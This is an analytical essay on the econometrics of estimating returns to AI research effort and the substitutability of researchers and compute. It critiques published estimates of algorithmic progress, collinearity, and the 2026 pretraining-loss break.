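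The Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM is real, because a laboratory without the Transformer would need far more chips. But the advantage grows only while compute grows. Forecasts of a software-driven acceleration usually hold compute fixed, so this source of measured progress would disappear just when the forecast begins. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their conversion from efficiency to capability assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale.

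The extrapolation is the weak part of this evidence. It runs from a measured point at 10^16 operations to a 2023 budget more than a million times larger, so small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the total. Changing the gap between the two exponents by up to a quarter in either direction gives totals between 485 and 35,860, compared with the original 3,360. Gundlach and colleagues also say that more careful tuning might have improved how LSTMs scale. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress is more secure than the 3,360 figure, because it holds across these tests.

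Estimates of software growth vary enough to change r substantially. In the table, r is the logarithmic growth of software divided by that of research effort, which is assumed to triple each year, as in the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues. The first two rows draw on work by Gundlach and colleagues, and the others on estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. "All stages" includes the training that follows pretraining.

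| What the estimate covers | Software growth per year | Return to all research inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5× | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.1× | 0.68 |
| Pretraining, from published results | 3× | 1.00 |
| All stages, lower estimate | 3.5× | 1.14 |
| All stages, higher estimate | 10× | 2.10 |

The rows cover different things, so they don't all conflict. But each is a reasonable candidate for "software progress", and an analyst could get any of these returns without changing any assumptions about researchers or chips.

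### Selection bias in published results

Gundlach and colleagues ran their own experiments. Ho and colleagues instead collected the published results of hundreds of language models and estimated how the loss fell over time after accounting for model size and data. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that this gives the wrong answer if laboratories choose their compute after seeing how good their algorithms are. Whitfill simplifies the problem to one input, the amount of training data D:

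log(loss) = constant − b · log D − h · year − b · q

Here q, which the analyst cannot observe, is the quality of a laboratory's algorithms compared with those of other laboratories in the same year. The rate of algorithmic progress is h/b, the yearly growth in data that would have reduced the loss as much as the year's algorithmic progress did.

If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, a regression that omits q attributes some of the benefit of their algorithms to the data. The estimate of b is then too high, and progress looks too slow. This is plausible, because a company that handles large datasets well is probably good at other engineering too. But the bias could also go the other way, because a company whose algorithms are good enough to lead the market with a modest dataset has little reason to pay for a larger one. The estimate of b would then be too low, and progress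 would look too fast.

Whitfill's evidence favors the second possibility. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a value of about 0.37 for b, while Ho and colleagues estimate about 0.04. If the higher figure is right, Ho and colleagues overstated the rate of progress by a factor of about nine, because b is the denominator. Whitfill describes this as a first pass, and the two figures could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the models in their data.

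Whitfill also ran simulations with the actual dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues, setting true progress at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% when the correlation between data and hidden quality was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much laboratories differ in quality, which Whitfill had to assume. Nobody knows even the sign of the real correlation, and collecting more published results of the same kind would not reveal it.

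### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up, using four measures of output: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, its own mathematics index, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets. For each measure, it fitted eight curves to the earlier data, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. It checked how well each curve predicted the following months, then added another observation and repeated the test.

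Progress had accelerated on three of the measures. Two straight lines fitted these best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line fitted best, so there was no sign of acceleration.

An analyst who assumed that research inputs had kept growing at the same rate would conclude from the ECI that returns to research had at least doubled, but from WeirdML V2 that they had not changed. Choosing between the two measures is awkward because WeirdML is arguably closer to AI research than competition mathematics.

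Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 differs because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in recent training. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML V2 results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real change. The agreement among the other three is weaker evidence of a general speedup because they mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can therefore train models intensively. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

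### From lower loss to better research

Despite these problems, AI researchers have a much better measure of technology than economists studying firms had. Loss on a fixed text is precise, and anyone with the same model and text can reproduce it. Gundlach and colleagues estimate their exponents to within 0.001. Researchers can also rerun old algorithms on new machines, whereas economists cannot find out what a 1975 chemical company would have produced with 1985 methods. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight graphics processors. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should adopt perplexity, another form of loss, as a common measure of progress.

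The AI equation needs a measure of how much software improvements help with research, and a lower loss does not provide one. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, so loss alone would show almost no progress between them, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

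Loss can also improve faster than capability. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026, but the ECI shows no matching break in trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suspect, but have not yet shown, that this gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

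Davidson and Houlden measure software in parallel copies instead of loss, but the available measurements are hard to convert into copies. For example, halving the compute needed to train a model doesn't necessarily halve the compute needed to run it.

Cunningham and colleagues provide figures for a rough conversion from software progress to numbers of AI researchers. Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, if it helps as much as doubling training compute. Estimates of the tradeoff between training a better model and running more copies imply that each point is equivalent to running 16% to 35% more copies. Doubling efficiency is therefore equivalent to having about 2 to 3.9 times as many AI researchers. At the low end of that range, r needs almost no adjustment, but at the high end, r needs to be only about half as high for progress to accelerate. With an r of 0.75, progress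 would fade in the first case and accelerate in the second. The 16% to 35% range comes from combining two studies that used different tasks and different generations of models.

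## Estimating returns to research effort from short, trending series

Even with a perfect measure of software, an analyst estimating r has to work out which inputs produced the progress. Inputs that grow steadily together give almost no information about this, however fast they grow.

Economists ran into the problem when they tried to measure how long R&D takes to pay off. In principle, a regression can include this year's R&D, last year's and the year before's, each with its own coefficient. But companies rarely change their research budgets much from year to year. In one sample that Hall and colleagues describe, the variance of R&D growth rates within firms was only about 4% of the variance of R&D levels. In American data, the logarithm of a firm's R&D typically has a correlation of 0.99 with its value one year earlier and 0.96 with its value three years earlier. A firm that spent heavily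 in 1985 had usually spent heavily in 1984 and 1983 too, so economists could not tell which year's research had raised its sales in 1986. Attempts to estimate more than one R&D coefficient gave very unstable results, and Hall and colleagues call the effort "a futile exercise".

AI laboratories change their inputs much faster than firms whose budgets barely move. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers grow two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips 3.3-fold. Rapid growth alone doesn't help a regression separate the effects of two inputs, which it does by comparing years when one input grew unusually fast with years when it did not. If both inputs grow at constant rates, there are no such years.

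### A worked example with two inputs

Imagine a laboratory whose software grows by 1.1 log points a year, its research labor by 0.5 and its research compute by 1.0. (Log points are units of the natural logarithm, so these rates correspond to multiplying by about 3, 1.65 and 2.7.) Suppose that the analyst somehow knows that β is 1. Software grows at a steady rate only if the growth of the two inputs exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of progress, so

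0.5a + 1.0c = 1.1

This is one equation with two unknowns. The table lists three solutions, with the value of r for each when compute is fixed. The last column gives software growth in a year when the laboratory freezes its compute but keeps hiring as before.

| a | c | r | Software growth with compute frozen for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.43× |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 2.28× |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 2.16× |

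All three rows fit the historical record equally well. If AI took over the research while compute stayed fixed, progress would continue at a constant pace in the top row and fade quickly in the bottom one. The data can't distinguish between the rows even though compute grows twice as fast as labor, because it does so every year.

An analyst who left out compute would get a = 2.2 and therefore r = 2.2, more than twice the highest value in the table and enough for a rapid acceleration. The mistake is easy to make because outsiders can count researchers more easily than experiments. Erdil and colleagues give it as an example of how a study of software efficiency could go wrong. Data may be another missing input. Patel and Han attribute more of the recent gains in small models to better datasets than to better training recipes. If laboratories bought some of that improvement from suppliers, spending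 on data also belongs in the equation, which would make three unknowns.

Even a year in which only one input moved would reveal little about r. In the frozen year in the last column, software would grow 2.43-fold in the top row and 2.16-fold in the bottom row, a difference of about an eighth, although r is five times as high in the top row. Published estimates of yearly software growth vary far more than that, from 1.5-fold to tenfold. The analyst would need a much better measure of software growth or a much longer freeze, and no laboratory would agree to the longer freeze.

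Studies of many firms can also compare firms that expanded their research in a given year with firms that did not, because the yearly term in the regression absorbs anything that affects every firm at once. A single series for a whole economy has only one observation per year, so a term for each year would account for all of it. Hall and colleagues consider this enough to make analyzing national data effectively impossible. Some economists use a smooth time trend instead, which Hall and colleagues find fairly unsatisfactory. In the example above, a trend would fit perfectly with a and c both at zero, which would imply that neither researchers nor computers had contributed anything.

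### The first estimates for software

Several later models take their value of r from Erdil and colleagues, who tried to estimate it for the American economy, computer chess and four other kinds of software. Their equation has a single research input with exponent λ, so r is λ/β. Where they had plenty of data, they added random disturbances to the equation and searched for the exponents that made the observed history most probable, rather than just dividing growth rates. They report that the form they chose for these disturbances substantially affects the results.

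For the American economy, Erdil and colleagues used yearly figures for productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014, which have a correlation of 0.974. By a rule of thumb they derive, a correlation of ρ multiplies the effective number of observations by 1 − ρ² when estimating λ and β separately. The 67 yearly values are therefore equivalent to about three observations. They estimate β at 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5, and λ at 1.3 with a standard error of 0.8.

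The ratio of the two exponents, r, is much more precise, at about 0.25 with a standard error of 0.06, provided that λ is positive. With one input, two steady trends are enough to estimate r, even though they provide little information about either exponent. They are not enough for the AI equation, which has two inputs, because r then depends on how the combined effect divides between them.

The proviso about λ also matters, because Erdil and colleagues could not reject that λ is zero (p = 0.13), which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six. They conclude that anyone who believes more researchers caused American productivity to grow needs other reasons to believe it.

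Chess provided better data, with 255 observations of efficiency and a much weaker correlation between the input and efficiency series. Erdil and colleagues converted the Stockfish engine's playing strength into computational efficiency, counting about 99 rating points as a doubling. They measured input as the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, where developers try out proposed changes. They estimated λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and r at 0.825. The standard error of r is 0.15, so the estimate is compatible with an r of 1.

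This is the strongest evidence in their study that research input affects software progress at all (p = 0.004). But when they fitted the model to the first 80% of the data and used it to predict the rest, it did only slightly better than a model that ignored research input. The input is also closer to research compute than to labor, because a Fishtest test consists of computers playing games. An r of 0.825 for chess is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a laboratory added researchers but no machines.

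For chess, efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%. Dividing these growth rates gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value, probably because progress had not settled into a steady rate. In this equation, a gap between actual and steady growth closes at a rate of roughly λ times the growth rate of the input. For Stockfish this is about 9% a year, so half the gap would remain after nearly eight years. If early progress was unusually fast, dividing the average growth rates overstates the return to research.

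This problem should be smaller in AI data because the inputs grow quickly. If all inputs triple each year and their exponents add to 0.6, half the gap closes in about a year. Closing half the gap takes about three years if the combined exponent is 0.2, the average that Sequeira and Neves found for the equivalent exponent in older studies.

### Computer vision and the value of 1.4

For the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one observation each, the average rate of progress over the whole period. As the input, they used the number of people who had published papers on each subject, counted from OpenAlex, a database of research publications. One observation cannot determine the parameters, so they used a Bayesian method, starting with a broad range of plausible values and using the observation to narrow it.

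| Field | Period | Software doubling time | Median r | 90% interval | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

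All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for logic solvers (programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true) lies entirely above 1. Logic solvers also have the weakest output data. Erdil and colleagues derived their two-year doubling time by combining the traditional doubling time for hardware with a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

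A single observation narrowed the 90% range for r in computer vision from 0.03–37 to 0.8–2.4, which looks surprisingly narrow. Much of this precision comes from an assumption about the starting point. Erdil and colleagues set the starting range so that each field would typically begin close to its steady rate of growth, where r equals the ratio of the growth rates. A median (1.44) almost identical to that ratio (1.45) is therefore to be expected. In chess, the one software field with enough data to check, the ratio was wrong by a factor of three. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of starting range has a significant effect and that they can't test the model's fit with a single observation. The separate exponents remain very uncertain, with 90% intervals of 0.22 to 4.05 for β and 0.29 to 6.02 for λ.

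Counting authors also leaves out compute. If research compute in computer vision had grown as fast as the number of authors and contributed equally to progress, r would be about 0.7 with compute held fixed, instead of 1.4.

Counting researchers too narrowly could cause an error in the other direction. Erdil and colleagues counted only papers tagged with both computer vision and deep learning, the neural-network approach that took over the field after 2012. The figures in the table imply that the number of people writing such papers grew by almost 90% a year. If the count had included everyone in computer vision, and that larger group had grown by 20% a year, the ratio would have been about 5. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow measures can grow much faster than broad ones when a field is new, and they see no principled way to choose between them with so little data. Bloom and colleagues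 had a similar difficulty with the price of artificial light, which they left out of their study because they could not construct a research series that covered generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

Forecasters have nevertheless used the value of about 1.4 for computer vision, usually with adjustments. *GATE* derives a β of 0.32 from a return of 1.25 for software in general, with an uncertainty in β of about a factor of ten. If that range is centered on 0.32, it corresponds to values of r from about 0.4 to 4.

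### Using spending to weigh the inputs

A newer estimate by Cunningham and colleagues suggests a way around collinearity, which is to take the inputs' weights from laboratories' budgets rather than from a regression. A laboratory that wants the most progress for its money will hire researchers until another dollar spent on staff gains as much as another dollar spent on compute. If it succeeds, each input's share of spending equals its share of the combined elasticity.

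In the worked example, suppose staff account for a third of research spending. Then c is twice a, the equation becomes 2.5a = 1.1, and r is 0.44. If staff account for half, r is 0.73. Given the staff share, the analyst gets a single answer without waiting for labor and compute to move separately.

The method requires laboratories to know what their inputs are worth. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a laboratory misjudges this, its budget reflects only its beliefs about their worth. If chips are also scarce, so that a laboratory cannot buy as many as it wants at the going price, it will spend less on compute than the rule requires, and the analyst will underestimate c and overestimate r.

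The budgets are mostly secret. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models, but they found no figures for the share of R&D spending that goes to running AI models as research assistants. Their own calibration doesn't need shares because they assume that total research effort triples each year, as staff and experimental compute each do. Software also triples, so the return to all inputs together is 1, which isn't directly comparable with 1.4. If staff received a third of the spending, that return would imply an r of only 0.33 with compute fixed.

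Input growth is less uncertain than software growth, but still uncertain enough to matter. The return would be 1.58 if research effort doubled each year, like the lower estimate for staff, and 0.92 if it grew 3.3-fold each year, like the stock of chips.

One research input, compute for internal coding assistance, has grown much faster than the rest. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used this way had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues infer that research effort must now be growing much faster, but they leave this out of the calibration because the share of spending is probably still low and their estimate of software growth dates from 2024. The effect depends heavily on the share of research spending. If that share rose from 0.05% to 5% over the six months, a spend-weighted index of research effort would rise by only about 5%. Doubling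 the share again, to 10%, would add about as much.

Dividing growth rates also assumes that software grows at a steady rate. The ratio is too high when progress is slowing, as in chess, and too low when progress is speeding up. If β is 1, research effort triples each year, and the growth rate of software itself rises by 20% a year, the ratio is about 0.17 below the true return. Cunningham and colleagues do not expect the method to hold if AI starts to speed up its own development, which is when an accurate r would be most useful.

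### Headcount, past effort and delays

Even the number of researchers is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues note that public headcounts usually cover all of a company's employees, including sales and support staff. They would like separate figures for researchers and engineers at each level of seniority.

A headcount also misses changes in what each person can do. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents have more than doubled individual researchers' output. Other estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues range from 1.4 to 2 times in a survey of technical workers to about 4 times among Anthropic's own staff. Cunningham and colleagues consider the estimate of 4 times very likely too high.

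These differences have a large effect on r. In the worked example, the analyst who ignored compute got an r of 2.2 from a headcount growing by 0.5 log points a year. If AI tools multiplied each researcher's output by 1.4 over two years, effective labor would grow by 0.67 log points a year and r would fall to about 1.6. A multiplier of 4 would reduce it to 0.9. Hiring can cause the opposite error. If a laboratory triples its staff and the new hires are less able than the existing staff, headcount overstates the growth of labor and the estimate of r is too low.

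Some estimates also require a figure for research done before the records begin. In studies of firms, economists usually estimate this starting stock by dividing the first year's R&D by the sum of R&D's growth rate and the depreciation rate. A firm whose spending grows by 5% a year, with 15% depreciation, would start with a stock of five times its first year's spending. After five years, the remainder of that assumed stock would still be about a third of the total. Hall and colleagues report that two studies found somewhat higher elasticities within firms when they built the stock from longer records.

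Rapid growth makes the starting stock less important in the long run, but AI records are short. Suppose a laboratory puts in 1, 3 and 9 units of research effort over three years while its software triples each year. If its earlier effort followed the same trend, it began with 0.5 units, so its cumulative effort grew 27-fold and r is 1. If it instead began with the equivalent of 5 units, because its founders had learned from years of published research, cumulative effort grew only 3.6-fold and r is about 2.6. If the trend continued for two more years, with 27 and 81 units, an analyst who used only those two years would estimate r at about 1.1 even with the larger starting stock.

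Erdil and colleagues avoid assuming a starting stock because the current level of technology in their equation represents all past research. The uncertainty is then in β, which determines how much past research slows further progress.

Delays between research and results are just as hard to estimate. Hall and colleagues cite a survey in which 45% of companies said it took one to two years to get from starting development to introducing a product, and 40% said two to five years. One statistical study found that firms' own research best explained productivity growth when the delay was set at 20 years. If research effort grows at a steady rate, the delay makes no difference to r. For example, if effort triples each year, effort two years ago is always a ninth of today's, and the constant θ absorbs the difference. Delays become a serious problem when the growth rate changes, because the analyst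 then has to decide which year's research to credit.

### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

Steady growth causes much of the difficulty in estimating returns, so a sudden change of pace might help. In November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which shows such a change. It covers 13 models trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two connected straight lines to the record. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

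But this is a break in the output, and separating labor from compute requires a break in the inputs. An analyst would need to know how OpenAI's research staff and experimental compute changed before and around February 2026. Cunningham and colleagues found no record of laboratories' R&D spending over time. An analyst who assumed that the inputs had kept growing at their old rates, and treated the fall in loss as software progress, would conclude that the return to research had risen sevenfold.

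A delay could produce much the same pattern with no change in returns. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong comments, points out that the break coincides with a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. According to gw, OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, and once it solved the problem, it could apply the accumulated research and use much more compute in quick succession. gw considers this the default explanation.

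A rough calculation suggests that accumulated research cannot fully explain the faster fall in loss. If loss fell at the old rate for the two years before the break and at the new rate for nine months after it, the total fall would be about 0.16. Spread evenly over those 33 months, that is about 0.06 a year, still nearly three times the old rate. Larger training runs could account for the rest, as gw's explanation implies, but gains from training compute are not software progress and should not count toward r.

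There is some disagreement about how much compute contributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator he identifies as from METR, who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI R&D comes from using compute more efficiently. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing each model's training compute alongside its loss.

### Earlier breaks and changing parameters

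Capability measures also had a break in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI notes that developers made several related changes within the same few months: they used more compute to run models, relied more on reinforcement learning, and trained models to reason in writing before answering. These changes are as hard to separate as the steady trends were, so the break does not solve the problem it was supposed to solve.

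Breaks at different laboratories may be more useful. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024, with later additions) argues that the 2024 acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index was an acceleration at OpenAI, which then led the field. Anthropic's models show no break in 2024 but a similar one in late 2025. In each case the rate of improvement roughly doubled. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's break came later because it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later, though many people attribute the break to coding agents that speed up research.

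Studies of firms can use differences in timing of this kind, which a single series lacks. If every laboratory had sped up in the same month, the cause could be anything that affected the whole industry. A change that reaches one laboratory a year before another is easier to trace to something the laboratory did. Kaplan has now published Anthropic's pretraining loss too, so analysts can make the same comparison for loss. Two laboratories are still very few, and nostalgebraist describes the data on Anthropic as sparse and noisy.

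How long a speedup lasts also gives some evidence about its cause. Suppose a new method made all research twice as productive, with the exponents and the growth of inputs unchanged. In the worked example, software growth would jump from 1.1 to 2.2 log points a year, but the faster progress would use up easy ideas sooner. Growth would fall back to about 1.3 after one year and 1.2 after two. A single improvement in research methods therefore can't explain a rate that doubles and stays doubled for two years, unless β is much smaller than in the example.

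OpenAI's rate appears to have stayed roughly constant after its 2024 break. This suggests a lasting change in the growth of inputs, in the exponents, or in how many index points a given software improvement adds. If the exponents changed, an r fitted to the whole period would average two different values and would not be accurate for the period before or after the break. An analyst could fit the data after the break separately, but for OpenAI's pretraining loss that would leave only a handful of models spanning less than a year.

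## Estimating how far labor can replace compute

Even when labor and compute grow together, their prices can help us estimate how they combine. Compute is quickly getting cheaper relative to researchers, so a laboratory that wants the most research for its money should buy more compute per researcher. Whitfill and Wu use the size of that response to estimate σ, the elasticity of substitution. Before their paper, forecasters had little evidence beyond the manufacturing estimates that Forethought criticizes.

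### From prices to σ

Suppose a researcher costs w a year and a unit of compute costs p. A laboratory that minimizes its costs gains as much research effort from its last dollar of labor L as from its last dollar of research compute C. In the constant-elasticity form, this means

[γ/(1 − γ)] · (C/L)^(−1/σ) = p/w

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

log(C/L) = σ · log(γ/(1 − γ)) + σ · log(w/p)

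The first term on the right is a constant, so σ is the slope of a line relating compute per researcher to the relative price of labor, both in logarithms. If researchers become ten times as expensive relative to compute, the laboratory raises compute per researcher 3.2-fold when σ is 0.5, tenfold when σ is 1, and 100-fold when σ is 2. As compute gets cheaper, its share of the budget grows if σ is above 1 and shrinks if σ is below 1.

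This regression needs no measure of software progress, which is a considerable advantage because the available measures disagree badly. It does assume that laboratories minimize their costs, and it requires accurate figures for both inputs and both prices.

(Some models of AI research contain a different elasticity of substitution, between research tasks such as writing code and choosing experiments. Tadepalli sets that one below 1 and leaves the role of experimental compute to future work.)

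### Data from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu's data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek from 2023. They report 27 yearly observations, although the years they list add up to 25.

| Quantity | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | PitchBook's estimates of headcount | Includes product and operations staff |
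| Pay | Financial statements of DeepMind and OpenAI; job postings and salary websites for the rest | Assumes that salary is 40% of total pay where statements are missing |
| Price of compute | Rental rates for the chips each laboratory probably used | The mix of chips is partly guesswork |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's list of notable models, added up by year | Repeats the previous year's figure if a laboratory released no major model |
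| Research compute | One third of training compute | Applies a press report about OpenAI in 2024 to every laboratory and year |

Many of these weaknesses are harmless if they stay the same from year to year. The regression gives each laboratory its own constant, which absorbs any error that multiplies that laboratory's figures by the same factor every year. For example, if half of OpenAI's staff had always worked in sales, the estimate of σ would not change.

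The regression gives a σ of 2.58, which would make labor and compute easy to substitute for each other. The standard error is 0.34, or 0.66 when Whitfill and Wu allow for mistakes in the data. The estimate is 2.64 without the 2024 data, 2.30 for DeepMind alone and 1.49 for the years since 2020.

They also calculated compute prices another way, which lowered the estimate of σ to 0.89. They describe all their checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but this estimate, unlike the main one, is below 1, which implies that compute eventually becomes a bottleneck. The statistical error is large enough that the true value could be 1 or slightly above. Still, changing the price calculation moved the estimate from strong substitutes to roughly Cobb-Douglas.

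### Counting experiments instead of raw compute

Whitfill and Wu also consider that a unit of compute may buy less research as models grow. A training run that would have tested an idea at full scale in 2019 might be a minor pilot study today. In their second version, the input is therefore the number of experiments that a laboratory could run at the scale of its largest models, which they calculate by dividing research compute by training compute. The regression becomes

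log(C/L) = constant + σ · log(w/p) + (1 − σ) · log(training compute)

This gives a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 allowing for errors in the data. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, so the result is treated as zero. Researchers and experiments would then be perfect complements, so a laboratory that hired more researchers without running more experiments would gain nothing.

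An invented example shows how the same history can support both conclusions. Suppose that over several years pay stays the same while the price of compute falls to a quarter of its starting level. A laboratory's staff grows 8-fold, and its research compute and training compute each grow 256-fold.

The laboratory's raw compute per researcher has risen 32-fold, or five doublings. The relative price of labor has risen fourfold, or two doublings. Dividing five by two gives a σ of 2.5.

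If we now count experiments, each one uses 256 times as much compute as before at a quarter of the price per unit, so it costs 64 times as much, or six doublings. The laboratory can still afford the same number of experiments, but it has eight times as many researchers, so experiments per researcher have halved three times. Dividing the three halvings by the six doublings gives a σ of 0.5.

The two calculations differ only in whether they treat research compute as having become cheaper or more expensive. If a laboratory bought much more compute as the price fell, it was substituting compute freely for labor, but if it kept buying compute as the price rose 64-fold, it must have found compute hard to replace.

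There is some reason to prefer the version with experiments, since small experiments could easily understate the benefits of changes that help more at larger scale, such as the move to Transformers. Davidson and Houlden also think the most important experiments use about as much compute as training a leading model. But researchers may get better at extrapolating from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that the ability to extrapolate from runs a thousandth the size does not affect σ if it stays constant. If it improved over the period, the version with experiments would exaggerate the growth in compute needed per experiment.

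### The missing series for research compute

The second estimate has a more basic problem. The number of frontier-scale experiments in the data never changes, because Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong.

It also puts training compute on both sides of the regression. Suppose Epoch AI's list misses a large model, so that a laboratory's recorded training compute for one year is a tenth of the true figure. Its recorded compute per researcher will also be a tenth of the true figure. In the equation, the two move one for one when σ is zero, so the gap in the list would bias the estimate toward perfect complements.

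This weakens one of Whitfill and Wu's arguments against the raw-compute version. They reason that if that version were correct, adding training compute to the regression would not change the estimate of σ. But with the same errors on both sides of the regression, the estimate could change a great deal even then.

A σ of zero is also hard to reconcile with hiring. If laboratories always used researchers and experiments in the same proportion, headcount should have stayed constant when the number of experiments did. But Whitfill and Wu estimate that headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year from 2022 to 2024. The invented example, which also has growing staff and a fixed number of experiments, gives a σ of 0.5. Researchers and experiments may well be complements, but the estimate of zero probably overstates how strongly they complement each other.

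A real series for research compute could change both results. Suppose the laboratory in the example could run only an eighth as many frontier-scale experiments by the end. Its real research compute would then have grown 32-fold instead of 256-fold, and both methods would give a σ of exactly 1.

The one-third ratio is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10%, a ratio of nine to one. The two ratios may rest on different definitions. The ratio's level would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did. Whitfill and Wu co-authored that later paper, which calls their earlier findings on σ inconclusive.

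### The 1978 impossibility result

Better data would not remove the whole difficulty. When economists estimate how easily machines replace workers in the wider economy, they must account for technology that may improve the productivity of one input more than the other. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, studied whether data could separate this bias from substitution. According to Oberfield and Raval's summary, economists cannot identify the elasticity from time series of output, inputs and marginal products alone. They also need input prices to move for reasons unrelated to the bias.

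For AI, let B be the amount of research that one unit of compute supports, relative to its starting value. The laboratory's choice becomes

log(C/L) = constant + σ · log(w/p) + (σ − 1) · log B

B could rise because software makes experiments cheaper, or fall because ideas need testing on ever larger models. Nobody observes it directly. In the invented example, where compute per researcher rose by five doublings and the relative price of labor by two, each assumption about B gives a different σ:

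| Research supported by a unit of compute at the end, relative to the start | σ |
|---|---|
| 4 times as much | 1.75 |
| The same | 2.5 |
| 1/32 as much | 0 |
| 1/256 as much | 0.5 |

All four rows fit the laboratory's purchases exactly. The second row is Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute model and the last is their model with experiments, so the two models amount to different assumptions about biased technical change. Choosing between them requires knowledge of how AI research works, because both fit the data on what laboratories bought and the prices they paid.

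*Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change* uses simulated data to show that σ can be estimated under some conditions, and that fitting the production function together with the equations for input choices works better than fitting a single equation. Whitfill and Wu fit a single equation, which avoids the problem of measuring each laboratory's software progress. Fitting the equations together would require that measure. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) show that a wrong assumption about technical change can also substantially bias the estimate of σ.

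Whitfill and Wu use the local wage for skilled workers as an instrumental variable, because AI researchers' pay and their use of compute might both rise when researchers become more productive. The resulting estimates are 2.77 for raw compute and 0.13 for experiments, so they still disagree. The instrument would help resolve the ambiguity from biased technical change only if the local wage moved independently of the size of frontier models, rather than mostly drifting upward as the models grew.

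### How much research depends on compute today

Many forecasters avoid the problem by setting σ to 1. Taken at face value, both of Whitfill and Wu's main estimates reject that value, with one above 1 and the other below. Forecasters who set σ to 1 still have to choose an exponent for compute, and the published choices differ widely.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), which supports the scenario *AI 2027*, starts from an informal Slack poll of six AI safety researchers. The median respondent expected to work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute, which implies an exponent of 0.22. Davidson and Houlden describe this as a finding from interviews that progress would be 40% slower. Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't use the poll's figure, because they reasoned that research at leading laboratories depends more heavily on compute. They assumed that it would run at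 40% of its current speed (60% slower), which raises the exponent to 0.40.

The adjustment matters because they then imagine researchers who think 30 times as fast and so have a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. They estimate that this would speed up research by a factor of about 7. With the exponent from the poll, the estimate would be about 14.

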